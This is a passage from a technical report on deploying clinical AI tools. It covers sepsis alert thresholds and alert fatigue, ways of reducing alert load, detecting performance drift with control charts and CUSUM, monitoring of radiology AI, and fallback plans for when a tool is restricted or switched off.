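|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts | 24 | 18 |
| False alerts | 97 | 29 |
| Missed cases | 6 | 12 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 38% |

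The sensitive setting misses half as many cases, so it looks safer when judged on accuracy alone. It finds six more patients but also produces 68 more false alerts, so only 8% of the extra alerts are correct.

Now let *a* be the share of true alerts that staff act on under the sensitive setting and *b* the share under the strict one. The sensitive setting catches more cases only if

24a > 18b, or a/b > 0.75

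If staff act on 80% of true alerts under the strict setting, they catch about 14 cases. To catch more with the sensitive setting, they must act on more than 60% of its true alerts. If the extra false alerts lead them to act on only 40%, they catch fewer than ten cases.

Response rates in practice vary more widely than this. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, whereas clinicians at the Johns Hopkins hospitals evaluated 89% of alerts from another system, TREWS. The two systems differ in much more than alert volume, so the gap does not measure fatigue.

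Neither setting is safer everywhere. An emergency department with a nurse assigned to check every sepsis alert may manage the sensitive setting, while a general ward at night may not. The comparison also leaves out the antibiotics that some falsely flagged patients will receive and the attention that sepsis alerts take from other warnings. Because the accuracy figures don't measure whether alerts lead to treatment, a hospital could try both settings on similar wards and count how many patients with sepsis staff treat promptly because of an alert.

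### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University. It marks the patient with an icon in the record without interrupting the clinician, who can open the alert, see why it appeared and enter a judgement on whether the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports results from five hospitals over two years ending in 2020. TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over 469,419 hospital visits, or 67 per 1,000, and flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of alerts, 73% within three hours, and judged that 38% of the patients they evaluated had sepsis.

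These response rates are unusually high, but some true warnings still had no effect. Of 9,805 visits that met the researchers' retrospective definition of sepsis, TREWS flagged 8,033, and clinicians confirmed the alert in 5,388. Counting only confirmed alerts, the sensitivity was 55%. Some of the remaining patients may already have been receiving treatment. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true alert if the patient lacked typical symptoms, which is when a warning could help most. They were also less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours.

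The mortality results, published in 2022, cover 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for severity and other differences, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this study a trial, but patients were not randomly assigned. All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares those whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly with the rest, and has no group without TREWS. Clinicians more often dismissed alerts for patients who were severely ill in other ways, and these patients may be more likely to die however clinicians respond to the alert. Statistical adjustment can correct for this difference only as far as the records capture it. Johns Hopkins and some of the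 researchers also have a financial interest in Bayesian Health, the company that sells the system. The results are consistent with a real benefit but cannot establish its size.

There is somewhat stronger evidence that other sepsis alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a cluster-randomised trial in Thailand. With a machine learning alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts, but no clear difference in admissions to intensive care.

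US regulators cleared a sepsis alert from Bayesian Health on 30 April 2026. Medical Device Network describes it as part of the TREWS platform. Bayesian Health (2026) announced the decision on 12 May and called the product the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive this type of clearance. In its decision summary, FDA (2026) reports a test on 7,732 visits to four hospitals, including 233 visits with sepsis. Sensitivity was 79.4% and specificity 89.5%, nearly the same as for the sensitive setting in the example above.

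The company had set a target of more than 80% for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval on both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity met the target, but sensitivity did not, because its interval began at 74.2%. FDA still cleared the device based on its overall performance. The test counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so the 79.4% sensitivity may include warnings that came too late to help. The test did not measure whether patients did better.

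The test also shows that counting patients understates the number of alerts. Per 1,000 visits, the device flagged 24 patients with sepsis and 101 without it. Because it can flag the same patient repeatedly, it produced 245 flags, about twice the number of flagged patients. Only 11.7% of the flags were correct, a figure more useful for predicting fatigue than the patient counts.

### Ways to reduce the load

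Tiering gives the most intrusive alerts to the most serious problems. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a three-level system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024, the software flagged 123,914 prescriptions as inappropriate:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged | Stopped |
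|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The table suggests that the reminders, which made up 42% of all flags, achieved almost nothing. It does not prove that stronger alerts attract more attention, because each level covered different problems and the mandatory level left doctors little choice. The danger of tiering is that a serious problem may be put in the lowest tier, where doctors will ignore it with the rest.

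Suppression removes an alert altogether. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a hospital switched off two types of alert that physicians found unhelpful, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. The alerts evidently had little effect on prescribing overall, but this result doesn't rule out a rare benefit, since preventing one serious error in every 10,000 alerts would not visibly change monthly prescribing totals.

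Narrower rules are often safer than switching off a whole category of alerts. A hospital could silence an allergy alert if the patient has since taken the same drug without a reaction. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examines this approach. The hospital could also silence repeat alerts for the same patient, but it should show them again when something relevant changes. For example, a kidney warning that a doctor rightly dismissed may apply two days later if the patient's kidney function has declined.

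Local review matters because an alert that is useless at one hospital can be useful at another. Reviewers in Boston approved most overrides of allergy alerts, while reviewers at the Saudi hospitals found allergy alerts among those staff most often overrode wrongly. A suppression rule copied from Boston could therefore hide true warnings in Saudi Arabia.

Too few alerts can also be a problem. At the Shanghai hospital, the rule for one children's nasal spray produced two to four flags a month until pharmacists revised it in April. The revised rule produced 3,022 in May. Doctors withdrew or changed 85% of the year's flagged prescriptions for the spray, so the old rule had probably been missing thousands of wrong doses.

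An alert budget sets a maximum number of alerts per ward or shift. The hospital can meet it on average by choosing a cut-off, as with the strict setting above, which produces 47 alerts per 1,000 patients, or software can rank patients and show only those at highest risk. A fixed maximum is dangerous when many patients fall ill at once. If a ward allows ten alerts a day and 12 patients develop sepsis, at least two will go unflagged even if the ranking is perfect. A budget should therefore limit the average number of alerts and allow more on days when more patients fall ill.

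Routing sends alerts to another professional. In Shanghai, when a pharmacist was online, the software forwarded prescriptions that a doctor had justified after a warning. Pharmacists objected to 220 of the 1,089 they answered, and doctors accepted 160 of these objections. But pharmacist review covered only 1.1% of all flagged prescriptions, and in about a fifth of those cases the pharmacist did not reply within 30 seconds, so the system let the prescription through. This time limit prevents delays for patients, but it also lets prescriptions through unreviewed when the pharmacist is too busy to respond.

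A model can also learn which alerts to hide. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes filters that learn from how individual prescribers respond to alerts, and reports that single-site studies have shown they are feasible. The safety of such a filter depends on its training data. In Boston, doctors overrode kidney and dose alerts equally often, about 97% of the time, but reviewers approved kidney overrides at twice the rate of dose overrides. A filter trained to predict overrides would hide both types, including the dose warnings that doctors were wrong to dismiss. Training on reviewers' judgements or patients' outcomes would avoid this, but such data are much scarcer.

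A good filter can do better than a stricter cut-off. Suppose it receives the 121 alerts from the sensitive setting and removes 70% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. About 29 false and 22 true alerts remain, compared with 29 false and 18 true under the strict setting. This gain is possible only if the filter uses information that the sepsis score lacks or uses badly. The filter still hides the alerts for two patients with sepsis, so the hospital needs to review a sample of the hidden alerts.

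### Alarms from the envelope itself

The monitors in a safety envelope add to the alert load they are supposed to control. The distance check for unusual patients described earlier had a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 1,000 eligible patients, it would wrongly flag about 50, more than the 47 alerts that the strict sepsis setting produces in total. The envelope's checks for missing data and implausible values, and its statistical alarms for drift, can add more.

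The number of false alarms grows with the number of checks. Take a hospital with 500 patients, a score that updates every 15 minutes, and ten checks on each update. That makes 480,000 checks a day:

500 × 96 × 10 = 480,000

If a system runs about 500,000 checks a day and staff can tolerate five false alarms a day, only about one check in 100,000 can raise a false alarm. Designers should therefore start from the total that staff can handle and divide it among the monitors. Setting each monitor's threshold separately, at a conventional false-alarm rate of 5% or 1%, would produce thousands of false alarms a day.

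In practice, false alarms cluster. One mistyped height would fail the same check 96 times a day, so the software should report a continuing fault once and not again until it changes. The stricter thresholds that make false alarms rare will also cause a check to miss more real faults or detect them later.

Many of these alarms do not need a clinician. Software can withhold a score when essential data are missing and send a list of data faults to the technical team. Clinicians then have fewer interruptions, but they need to remember that a withheld score does not mean the patient is well. Some clinicians in the survey on respiratory failure may have forgotten this.

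Experience with wearable monitors shows that a monitoring system can fail when it overloads staff with alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore warnings, and in some hospitals they avoided the alarms or deliberately switched them off. A hospital therefore needs to log which monitors are switched on and how quickly people respond to them, as well as how accurate they are.

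## Detecting drift after deployment

A hospital can end up relying on a tool that no longer performs as it did in local tests, even if alerts are few and staff are attentive. Checks on single patients, such as the distance check for unusual inputs, often miss this drift because every patient can look ordinary while the average across patients changes.

Few tools come with a plan for detecting drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports that the most common monitoring method among 16 radiologists interviewed in the United States and Europe was to compare the AI's results with radiology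 reports by hand, after the fact.

### What can change

The joint distribution of a tool's inputs *x* and the outcome *y* has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

A change in the mix of patients alters P(x), the distribution of the tool's inputs, and a change in how those inputs relate to disease alters P(y | x). Staff or equipment may also start to record the same patient differently, and somebody may change the tool itself.

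COVID-19 changed the mix of patients in hospitals. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% over the same period, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

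Clean examples of a changed link between data and disease are hard to find because the patients usually change too. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, cite a model that predicted which emergency patients were likely to need admission, using inputs such as breathing rate and how the patient arrived. It became less accurate when COVID-19 spread. A fast breathing rate may have come to mean something different, but the pandemic also changed who went to hospital. A new guideline on treating low blood pressure would be a cleaner example, since the same drug history would predict a different pressure.

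A model can become less accurate when a hospital changes how often it orders a test. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicted death in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. One hospital began to order fewer BNP tests (for heart failure) and, at a different time, fewer D-dimer tests (for blood clots). The change in BNP testing lowered the model's AUROC by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system, and the change in D-dimer testing lowered it by 0.16 among those with digestive disease. But the researchers found no data shift when two other hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive one.

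Faults in the tool are best documented for rule-based software. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions, some of which caused false alerts while others stopped alerts from appearing when they should have. A common cause was a list of drug routes that included some by which little of the drug enters the bloodstream, so the software could treat a skin cream like a tablet. Learned models change when a vendor issues a new version, as the Norwegian mammography data showed.

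A hospital can isolate changes in the tool by running it regularly on a fixed set of old cases. Because the cases stay the same, any difference from last month's outputs must come from the software. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends this re-scoring for AI systems that judge the output of other clinical AI. It adds that fixed cases cannot show whether a system is still reliable on current patients, so clinicians also have to review new cases.

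### What can be watched, and how soon

Some signals are available within minutes and others take years. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023, after testing it on older mammograms. Their figures give a timetable for one tool:

| Signal | When it is available | What it can miss |
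|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as scanner model and image format | Before the AI reads the image | A change in what cancer looks like on the image |
| Outputs, such as the share of women the AI would recall | About 18 minutes after the screen | Whether the recalls are correct |
| User behaviour, such as disagreement with the first human reader | About 2 days | Errors that the reader shares |
| Cancers found through this screen, and calibration against them | Up to 3 months | Cancers that everyone missed |
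| All cancers up to and including the next screen | 39 months | Little, but the result describes a tool from three years ago |

Early outcomes can make a tool look more accurate than it is. On the older mammograms, the AI's sensitivity was 91% when the researchers counted only cancers that screening had found at the time, but 54% when they added those that appeared over the following 39 months.

User behaviour is quick to measure but ambiguous. A rise in overrides may mean a sepsis alert has become less accurate, or that staff are getting too many alerts from other software. Calibration is a more specific measure. If fewer events occur than the tool predicted, either its predictions have become too high or treatment has prevented some of the events.

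When outcomes take a long time to observe, a hospital can monitor a substitute that is available sooner. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest checking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to day 5. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* distinguishes leading indicators from lagging ones for a live model that predicts emergency visits by cancer patients within 30 days. The leading indicators let the team check the model before the 30 days were over. A false alarm from a substitute leads only to an investigation, so the substitute doesn't have to meet the standard of an outcome in a drug trial.

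### Input shift without harm, and harm without input shift

Software can check for a shift without outcome data. It calculates how much a recent batch of patients differs from a reference batch, using the model's inputs or outputs, or a compressed version of an image. It then pools the patients and randomly reassigns them to two batches many times. If the random batches rarely differ as much as the real ones, the data have probably shifted.

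In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of comparison to 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group. The comparison detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the model's AUROC barely changed for 14 findings, none of which was COVID-19.

The test's sensitivity also depended heavily on the number of images. With 4,000 images in each batch, it detected a 40% increase in the proportion of men, but with 500 it detected none of the changes the researchers tried. A small radiology provider could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

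Even a large shift can have no effect on a model's output. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the internal features of two chest X-ray models only in directions that the final layer ignores. A monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor on the outputs correctly raised none, because the predictions were the same to 13 decimal places.

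They also blurred, darkened and otherwise degraded the images in 30 ways. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. The change in the average predicted probability best indicated how much the predicted risks worsened, but a feature-based measure best predicted loss of AUROC. Both models had performed below the researchers' minimum standard on these X-rays, so the exact rates may not apply to a good clinical tool. Consistent with these results, Dolin and colleagues conclude from statistical theory that a change in data and a loss of performance need separate tests.

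Performance can also fall when the inputs have not shifted. For example, a new treatment might halve the risk of the event that a tool predicts, while the hospital's patients and their blood results stay the same. Every predicted risk would then be twice as high as it should be, but no monitor of inputs or outputs could detect the problem because P(x) is unchanged.

AUROC can also stay high despite a serious problem, as the London deployment showed. Kelly and colleagues had set the AI's cut-off using data from 2016. In 2023 the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUROC was 0.98, as before. The AI still ranked women well, but its scores had moved relative to the cut-off. Nobody was recalled because of the AI, and the researchers reset the cut-off after monitoring the recall rate for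 about two weeks.

Newer equipment may explain part of this. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that an AI flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms when each of three devices had its own cut-off.

### Control charts and CUSUM

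Performance varies from week to week even when nothing is wrong. A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that separate ordinary variation from a probable change. Factories have long used such charts. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) applied them to a tool that predicts blood culture results in emergency departments.

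If a tool raises 50 alerts a week with a positive predictive value of 30%, about 15 are correct. The simplest chart, the Shewhart chart, uses each week's results separately. Its usual limit is three standard deviations from the average, which here means an alarm if five or fewer of the 50 alerts are correct. If the positive predictive value drops to 20%, the alarm will go off in only about one week in 21.

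The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small pieces of evidence instead. After each alert, it asks how much better a positive predictive value of 20% explains the result than one of 30% does:

- A false alert adds ln(0.80/0.70) = 0.134.
- A true alert adds ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.405.

The running total *S* starts at zero and cannot go below it:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + score of the latest alert)

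One true alert cancels about three false ones, so the total tends to grow only if more than three alerts in four are false. At 30%, the average alert lowers it by 0.028, and it stays near zero. At 20%, the average alert raises it by

0.8 × 0.134 − 0.2 × 0.405 ≈ 0.026

Suppose the alarm threshold is 4. Dividing 4 by the unrounded average gain of 0.0257 gives about 156 alerts, or roughly three weeks. The true average is nearer 125 alerts, because the floor at zero discards some of the evidence against a change. The time it takes to learn whether each alert was correct delays the alarm further. If that takes a week, the alarm comes about a month after the drop. If the tool predicts events within 30 days, the alarm comes more than seven weeks after the drop.

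The threshold also sets the rate of false alarms. At a threshold of 4, the chart would raise one about every 40 weeks while the tool was working normally. Raising the threshold to 5 would cut false alarms by nearly two-thirds but delay detection by about 39 alerts.

CUSUM's advantage over the Shewhart chart depends partly on the Shewhart limit. If the hospital loosened that limit to eight correct alerts, the Shewhart chart would also detect the drop in about three weeks, with a false alarm roughly once a year. CUSUM is most useful for smaller declines, which rarely trigger a Shewhart alarm in any single week.

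The arithmetic assumes that weeks differ only by chance. Kelly and colleagues found large weekly differences in the women who came for screening in London, and warn that this makes drift hard to detect. A hospital can correct for known patterns, such as winter infections, by plotting the difference between the observed result and the result expected for that time of year.

### Rare events and small groups

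CUSUM needs a certain number of cases, however long they take to arrive. A ward with five alerts a week would take about 31 weeks to collect 156 cases.

The same is true of a subgroup. Suppose five of the hospital's 50 weekly alerts concern patients over 80, and the positive predictive value falls to 20% only in that group. A separate chart for the group takes 31 weeks to raise an alarm. The hospital-wide chart cannot replace it, because the overall value falls only from 30% to 29%, and at 29% the running total still tends towards zero. Separate charts for age, sex, ward and ethnicity would cover more groups, but each alert would then count on several charts, and there would be more false alarms.

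An increase in missed cases takes longer still to detect. With the same threshold, a CUSUM chart needs about 196 patients who have the disease to detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%. A hospital with 33 sepsis cases a month would need six months to see that many. In breast screening, where about 8 women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening detects, the chart would need data from about 24,000 women. The hospital also has to follow up people who never had an alert to find the cases that the tool missed.

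### When a working tool spoils its own record

An alert is meant to prompt action, which may prevent the predicted event. Feng, Phillips and colleagues give the example of a tool that warns of dangerously low blood pressure within 30 minutes. Staff give fluids, the pressure stays up, and nobody can tell whether the warning was wrong or the treatment worked. As a result, the measured performance of a more effective tool appears to decline faster.

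Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with an alert would have the event if nobody treated them. Staff treat 80 of the 100, and treatment halves their risk, so the hospital observes 18 events. Its CUSUM chart was designed to detect a fall from 30% to 20%, so the chart will raise an alarm within a few weeks even though the tool's accuracy has not changed.

The opposite error is more dangerous:

| | Before | After |
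|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value if nobody acted | 30% | 20% |
| Alerted patients whom staff treat | 80% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value the hospital observes | 18% | 18% |

Here the tool has become much worse, and staff have noticed and mostly stopped acting on it. Because they treat less often, more of the predicted events happen, which exactly offsets the effect of the tool's decline. A chart of observed results would stay level, but a chart of how often staff treat after an alert would have shown the change.

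Sepsis scores can also be biased in the opposite direction, because their alerts may prompt the orders that define a case. This makes it hard to tell whether the observed figure is too high or too low. Tools that detect something already present, such as a bleed on a brain scan, largely avoid the problem because treatment cannot change what was on the scan.

### Withholding, randomising and adjusting

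The most reliable remedy is to withhold the tool's predictions for some randomly chosen patients. Their outcomes then show how accurate the tool is when it has not influenced care. Feng, Phillips and colleagues consider this the best approach statistically but say its ethics need examination, because hospital quality projects normally allow only minor departures from standard care.

If the software in the example withholds one alert in ten for monitoring, it withholds about 260 a year. Of those patients, 78 would be heading for the event, and alerts would have prevented 40% of these events. About 31 patients a year would therefore have an event that an alert would have prevented, unless staff noticed the danger in some other way. The hospital would get five unbiased results a week and would still need 31 weeks to detect the drop.

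Withholding alerts at random is hard to justify for a tool known to save lives. But few hospitals have proof that their alerts help patients. Without that proof, withholding some is easier to defend, and it also serves as a trial of the tool. A hospital could withhold only alerts just above the cut-off, where the risk is lowest, but it would then learn little about the sickest patients.

Another option is to randomise the treatment. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician decides whether to book a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge. A hospital could randomise who gets an appointment, with a higher probability for high-risk patients, but it could hardly randomise antibiotics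 for sepsis.

A hospital can try to get the same information from ordinary care through causal adjustment. It estimates each patient's probability of receiving the treatment they actually received, and weights the patient by one divided by that probability. If clinicians book no appointment for one in five high-risk patients, each of those patients counts five times, once for themselves and four times for the patients who did get an appointment.

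This places no burden on patients, but it relies on two assumptions. Every kind of patient must have some chance of going untreated, and the records must contain every reason that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome. The first assumption becomes weaker as the tool improves and clinicians trust it more. If only one high-risk patient in 50 goes without an appointment, that patient counts 50 times, and a single readmission can greatly change the result. Nobody can verify the second assumption from the data. If clinicians skipped the appointment for patients who looked well in ways the records don't capture, the weighted results would make the tool seem less accurate than it is.

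Feng and colleagues compared these approaches in simulations in which the tool deteriorated after 500 patients. A CUSUM chart with no adjustment was the fastest method when the tool got worse for everyone, but among the slowest in other settings. It was fast in the first case partly because the measured positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began to act on the predictions. Randomisation sped up detection when the tool failed for patients given the less common treatment, but slowed it when the tool failed for those given the usual one.

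The most sensitive of the adjusted methods checked whether predicted risks were too extreme compared with the outcomes of similar patients who received the same care. It needs no weights and performed about as well on ordinary records as on randomised data, which makes it the most attractive option for most hospitals. However, it still relies on the records including the factors that influenced treatment decisions. It can also raise an alarm over a small group for whom the tool was never well calibrated.

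According to *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), this type of check remains valid if the bias in who gets treated stays constant over time, even when the records do not explain it, because a constant bias cannot look like a change. That condition does not hold in the table's example, where staff lose faith in the tool.

### Monitoring radiology AI without ground truth

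In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University tried to avoid waiting for outcomes. They built a monitor for commercial software that checks head CT scans for bleeding. They trained five models with different designs on up to 18,370 labelled scans from a public dataset. Each model analyses every new scan independently, and the monitor counts how many of the five give the same result as the commercial tool. The monitor doesn't need access to the tool's inner workings or the correct answer for the new scan.

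The monitor shows the radiologist a message to trust the tool's answer more than usual, as much as usual, or less than usual. When the tool reports a bleed, the message is to trust it less if at most two of the five models agree. When the tool reports no bleed, the message is to trust it less only if none of the five agrees.

On 2,919 scans from Stanford, agreement was informative. The table separates the tool's answers by whether all five models supported them:

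| Tool's answer | Models | Tool right | Tool wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All agreed | 632 | 21 | 3% |
| Bleed | At least one disagreed | 151 | 39 | 21% |
| No bleed | All agreed | 847 | 117 | 12% |
| No bleed | At least one disagreed | 697 | 415 | 37% |

The most worrying result is that the tool and all five models missed the same 117 bleeds, 22% of all the bleeds the tool missed. In those cases the monitor would have signaled to the radiologist that a wrong answer deserved more confidence. Most of the shared errors involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed, so the monitor, like the shield and clinician discussed earlier, tends to fail in the same cases as the first safeguard. Bleeds were unusually common in this test, appearing in 45% of scans. If only 5% of scans had bleeds, and the error rates for scans with and without bleeds stayed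 the same, fewer than 1% of the unanimous "no bleed" answers would be wrong.

The benefit of the warnings also depends on how common bleeds are. At a prevalence of 5%, reviewing the doubtful "bleed" answers would raise the accuracy of such answers by a relative 38%, with unnecessary reviews in 0.14% of cases. For "no bleed" answers, the gain would be 0.41%, with unnecessary reviews in 1.4%. These gains are upper limits because the calculation assumes that radiologists correct every error the monitor flags, and no radiologist used the monitor in the study.

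In their May 2026 policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues argue that policymakers should consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. They acknowledge that the monitor must be trained on labelled scans for each new use, and that smaller hospitals may not have these scans. The monitor's performance also varied by gender, age and race, probably because the training data included too few patients from some groups or differed from the Stanford data.

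The study tested the monitor on individual scans and did not test whether it can detect drift. Fang and colleagues propose tracking agreement between the commercial tool and the five models over days, weeks or months, and investigating unusual changes. A fall in agreement could mean that the tool had become less accurate, but it could also mean that a new scanner had made the five models less accurate without affecting the tool. If the scanner caused the tool and the five models to make the same errors, agreement would stay high while accuracy fell. Radiologists would still have to label a sample of recent scans to find out which had happened.

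## What happens when a limit is crossed

A drift alarm rarely identifies the cause, so a hospital usually has to act before anyone has found it. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, recommends deciding in advance which results should lead staff to retrain, restrict or withdraw a tool. Otherwise the tool may keep running while people argue about whether the results are bad enough to act on.

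### Responses from mildest to most severe

The table applies six possible responses to a sepsis score.

| Response | A case it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warning on the output | A patient's latest blood count is 20 hours old | Staff may ignore the warning |
| Withholding one result | A patient's ventilator data are missing | Staff may read the gap as low risk |
| Tighter threshold | Scores have risen for everyone since the laboratory changed its equipment | More missed cases |
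| Restriction to fewer patients | The score fails only in intensive care | Excluded patients may be those at highest risk |
| Return to an earlier version | Alerts doubled the day after an update | No help if the patients have changed |
| Shutdown | Most alerts are wrong and nobody knows why | Staff lose the correct alerts too |

A tighter threshold protects only against false alerts. In the earlier comparison of two sepsis settings, the strict one produced far fewer of them but missed twice as many cases. If the problem is missed sepsis, the hospital has to loosen the threshold and accept more alerts.

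Returning to an earlier version can also make matters worse. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, could deteriorate noticeably and still be better than version 1. The old version needs its own cut-off and must work with the hospital's current data feeds.

Between restriction and shutdown, a hospital can keep the tool running but hide its output from staff. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls this silent deployment, and hospitals also use it to test tools before launch. The hospital keeps collecting results, so it can check whether a repair has worked, and the tool's alerts no longer influence the outcomes used to judge it.

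### Why silence can be dangerous

Switching a tool off returns a hospital to standard care only if staff still provide that care. Suppose nurses used to find 60 of every 100 sepsis cases promptly through regular checks. A new alert raised this to 75, and the nurses gradually dropped some of the checks. The alert then deteriorates, and the hospital finds only 50. If the hospital only switches the alert off, it may find 40. If it also restores the checks the same day, it should find about 60 again.

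These figures are invented, and the evidence for the effect is indirect. The main evidence is that clinicians in the respiratory failure survey omitted treatments when software deferred to them, and that adenoma detection fell after AI was introduced into routine colonoscopy.

A shutdown therefore needs a prepared fallback. Before it allows each action, the Simplex switch described earlier confirms that its backup could take over. A hospital can't run that check minute by minute, but it can write down what staff will do without the tool, have them practise it, and put a notice on every screen where the score used to appear. Someone also has to review recent patients whom the faulty tool rated as low risk. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends having a tested fallback in place by the time a tool enters its first live pilot.

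The fallback also needs enough staff. A breast-screening programme that had cut its staff to match the savings in the Spanish trial would need 2.7 times as many readings on the day it switched the software off. BMJ Future Health (2026) points out that human oversight in general assumes that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can also supervise an algorithm. If the algorithm were switched off, the same clinicians would have to take over its work.

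### AEGIS: rules for updating and raising the alarm

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, turn some of these decisions into rules that software can apply. AEGIS is mainly for manufacturers that retrain a model as new patient data arrive, and it has three modules:

- The data module maintains a training set that grows each round, a "golden" test set that never changes, and a "drifting" set containing the newest batch of patients. The newest batch joins the training set after testing.
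- The monitoring module measures accuracy, fairness and shifts in the inputs.
- The decision module determines whether the new version may go live and, separately, whether the version already in use is still safe.

In the test on sepsis, the decision module checked each new version against these rules in order and stopped at the first that applied:

1. Reject the version if its sensitivity on the golden set is below 0.65.
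2. Send it for clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version.
3. Approve it conditionally, with closer monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted or if its fairness or explainability is a concern.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm for the version in use goes off if that version's sensitivity on the newest batch is below 0.65 or well below its result on the golden set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted.

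The best feature of the AEGIS design is that it decides whether to accept an update separately from whether to raise an alarm about the current version, because rejecting an update does not make the current version safe. The worst output is "reject" together with an alarm, which means the current version may be failing and there is nothing better to install. Afdideh and colleagues say this calls for more than an ordinary return to an earlier version and should be escalated to the regulator. The hospital would then depend on its clinical fallback, which the AEGIS rules do not cover.

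The sepsis test used public records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital, with 4,067 of them in the golden set. The model used data from each patient's complete stay, so it was not a real early warning. The researchers altered the later batches to produce particular decisions:

| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Specificity | Inputs shifted | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0.926–0.933 | 0% | Approve |
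| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 41% | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 ordinary records | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 grossly distorted records | 0.697 | 0.956 | 100% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 ordinary records | 0.824 | 0.856 | 3% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 100% | Reject, with alarm |

Round 8 appears to break the stated rules. Its sensitivity was 0.026 below the first approved version's 0.723, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.015. Round 7 went to clinical review for a smaller drop of 0.021. The rules on shifted inputs also have a gap, because a shift of 80% triggers neither conditional approval nor an alarm.

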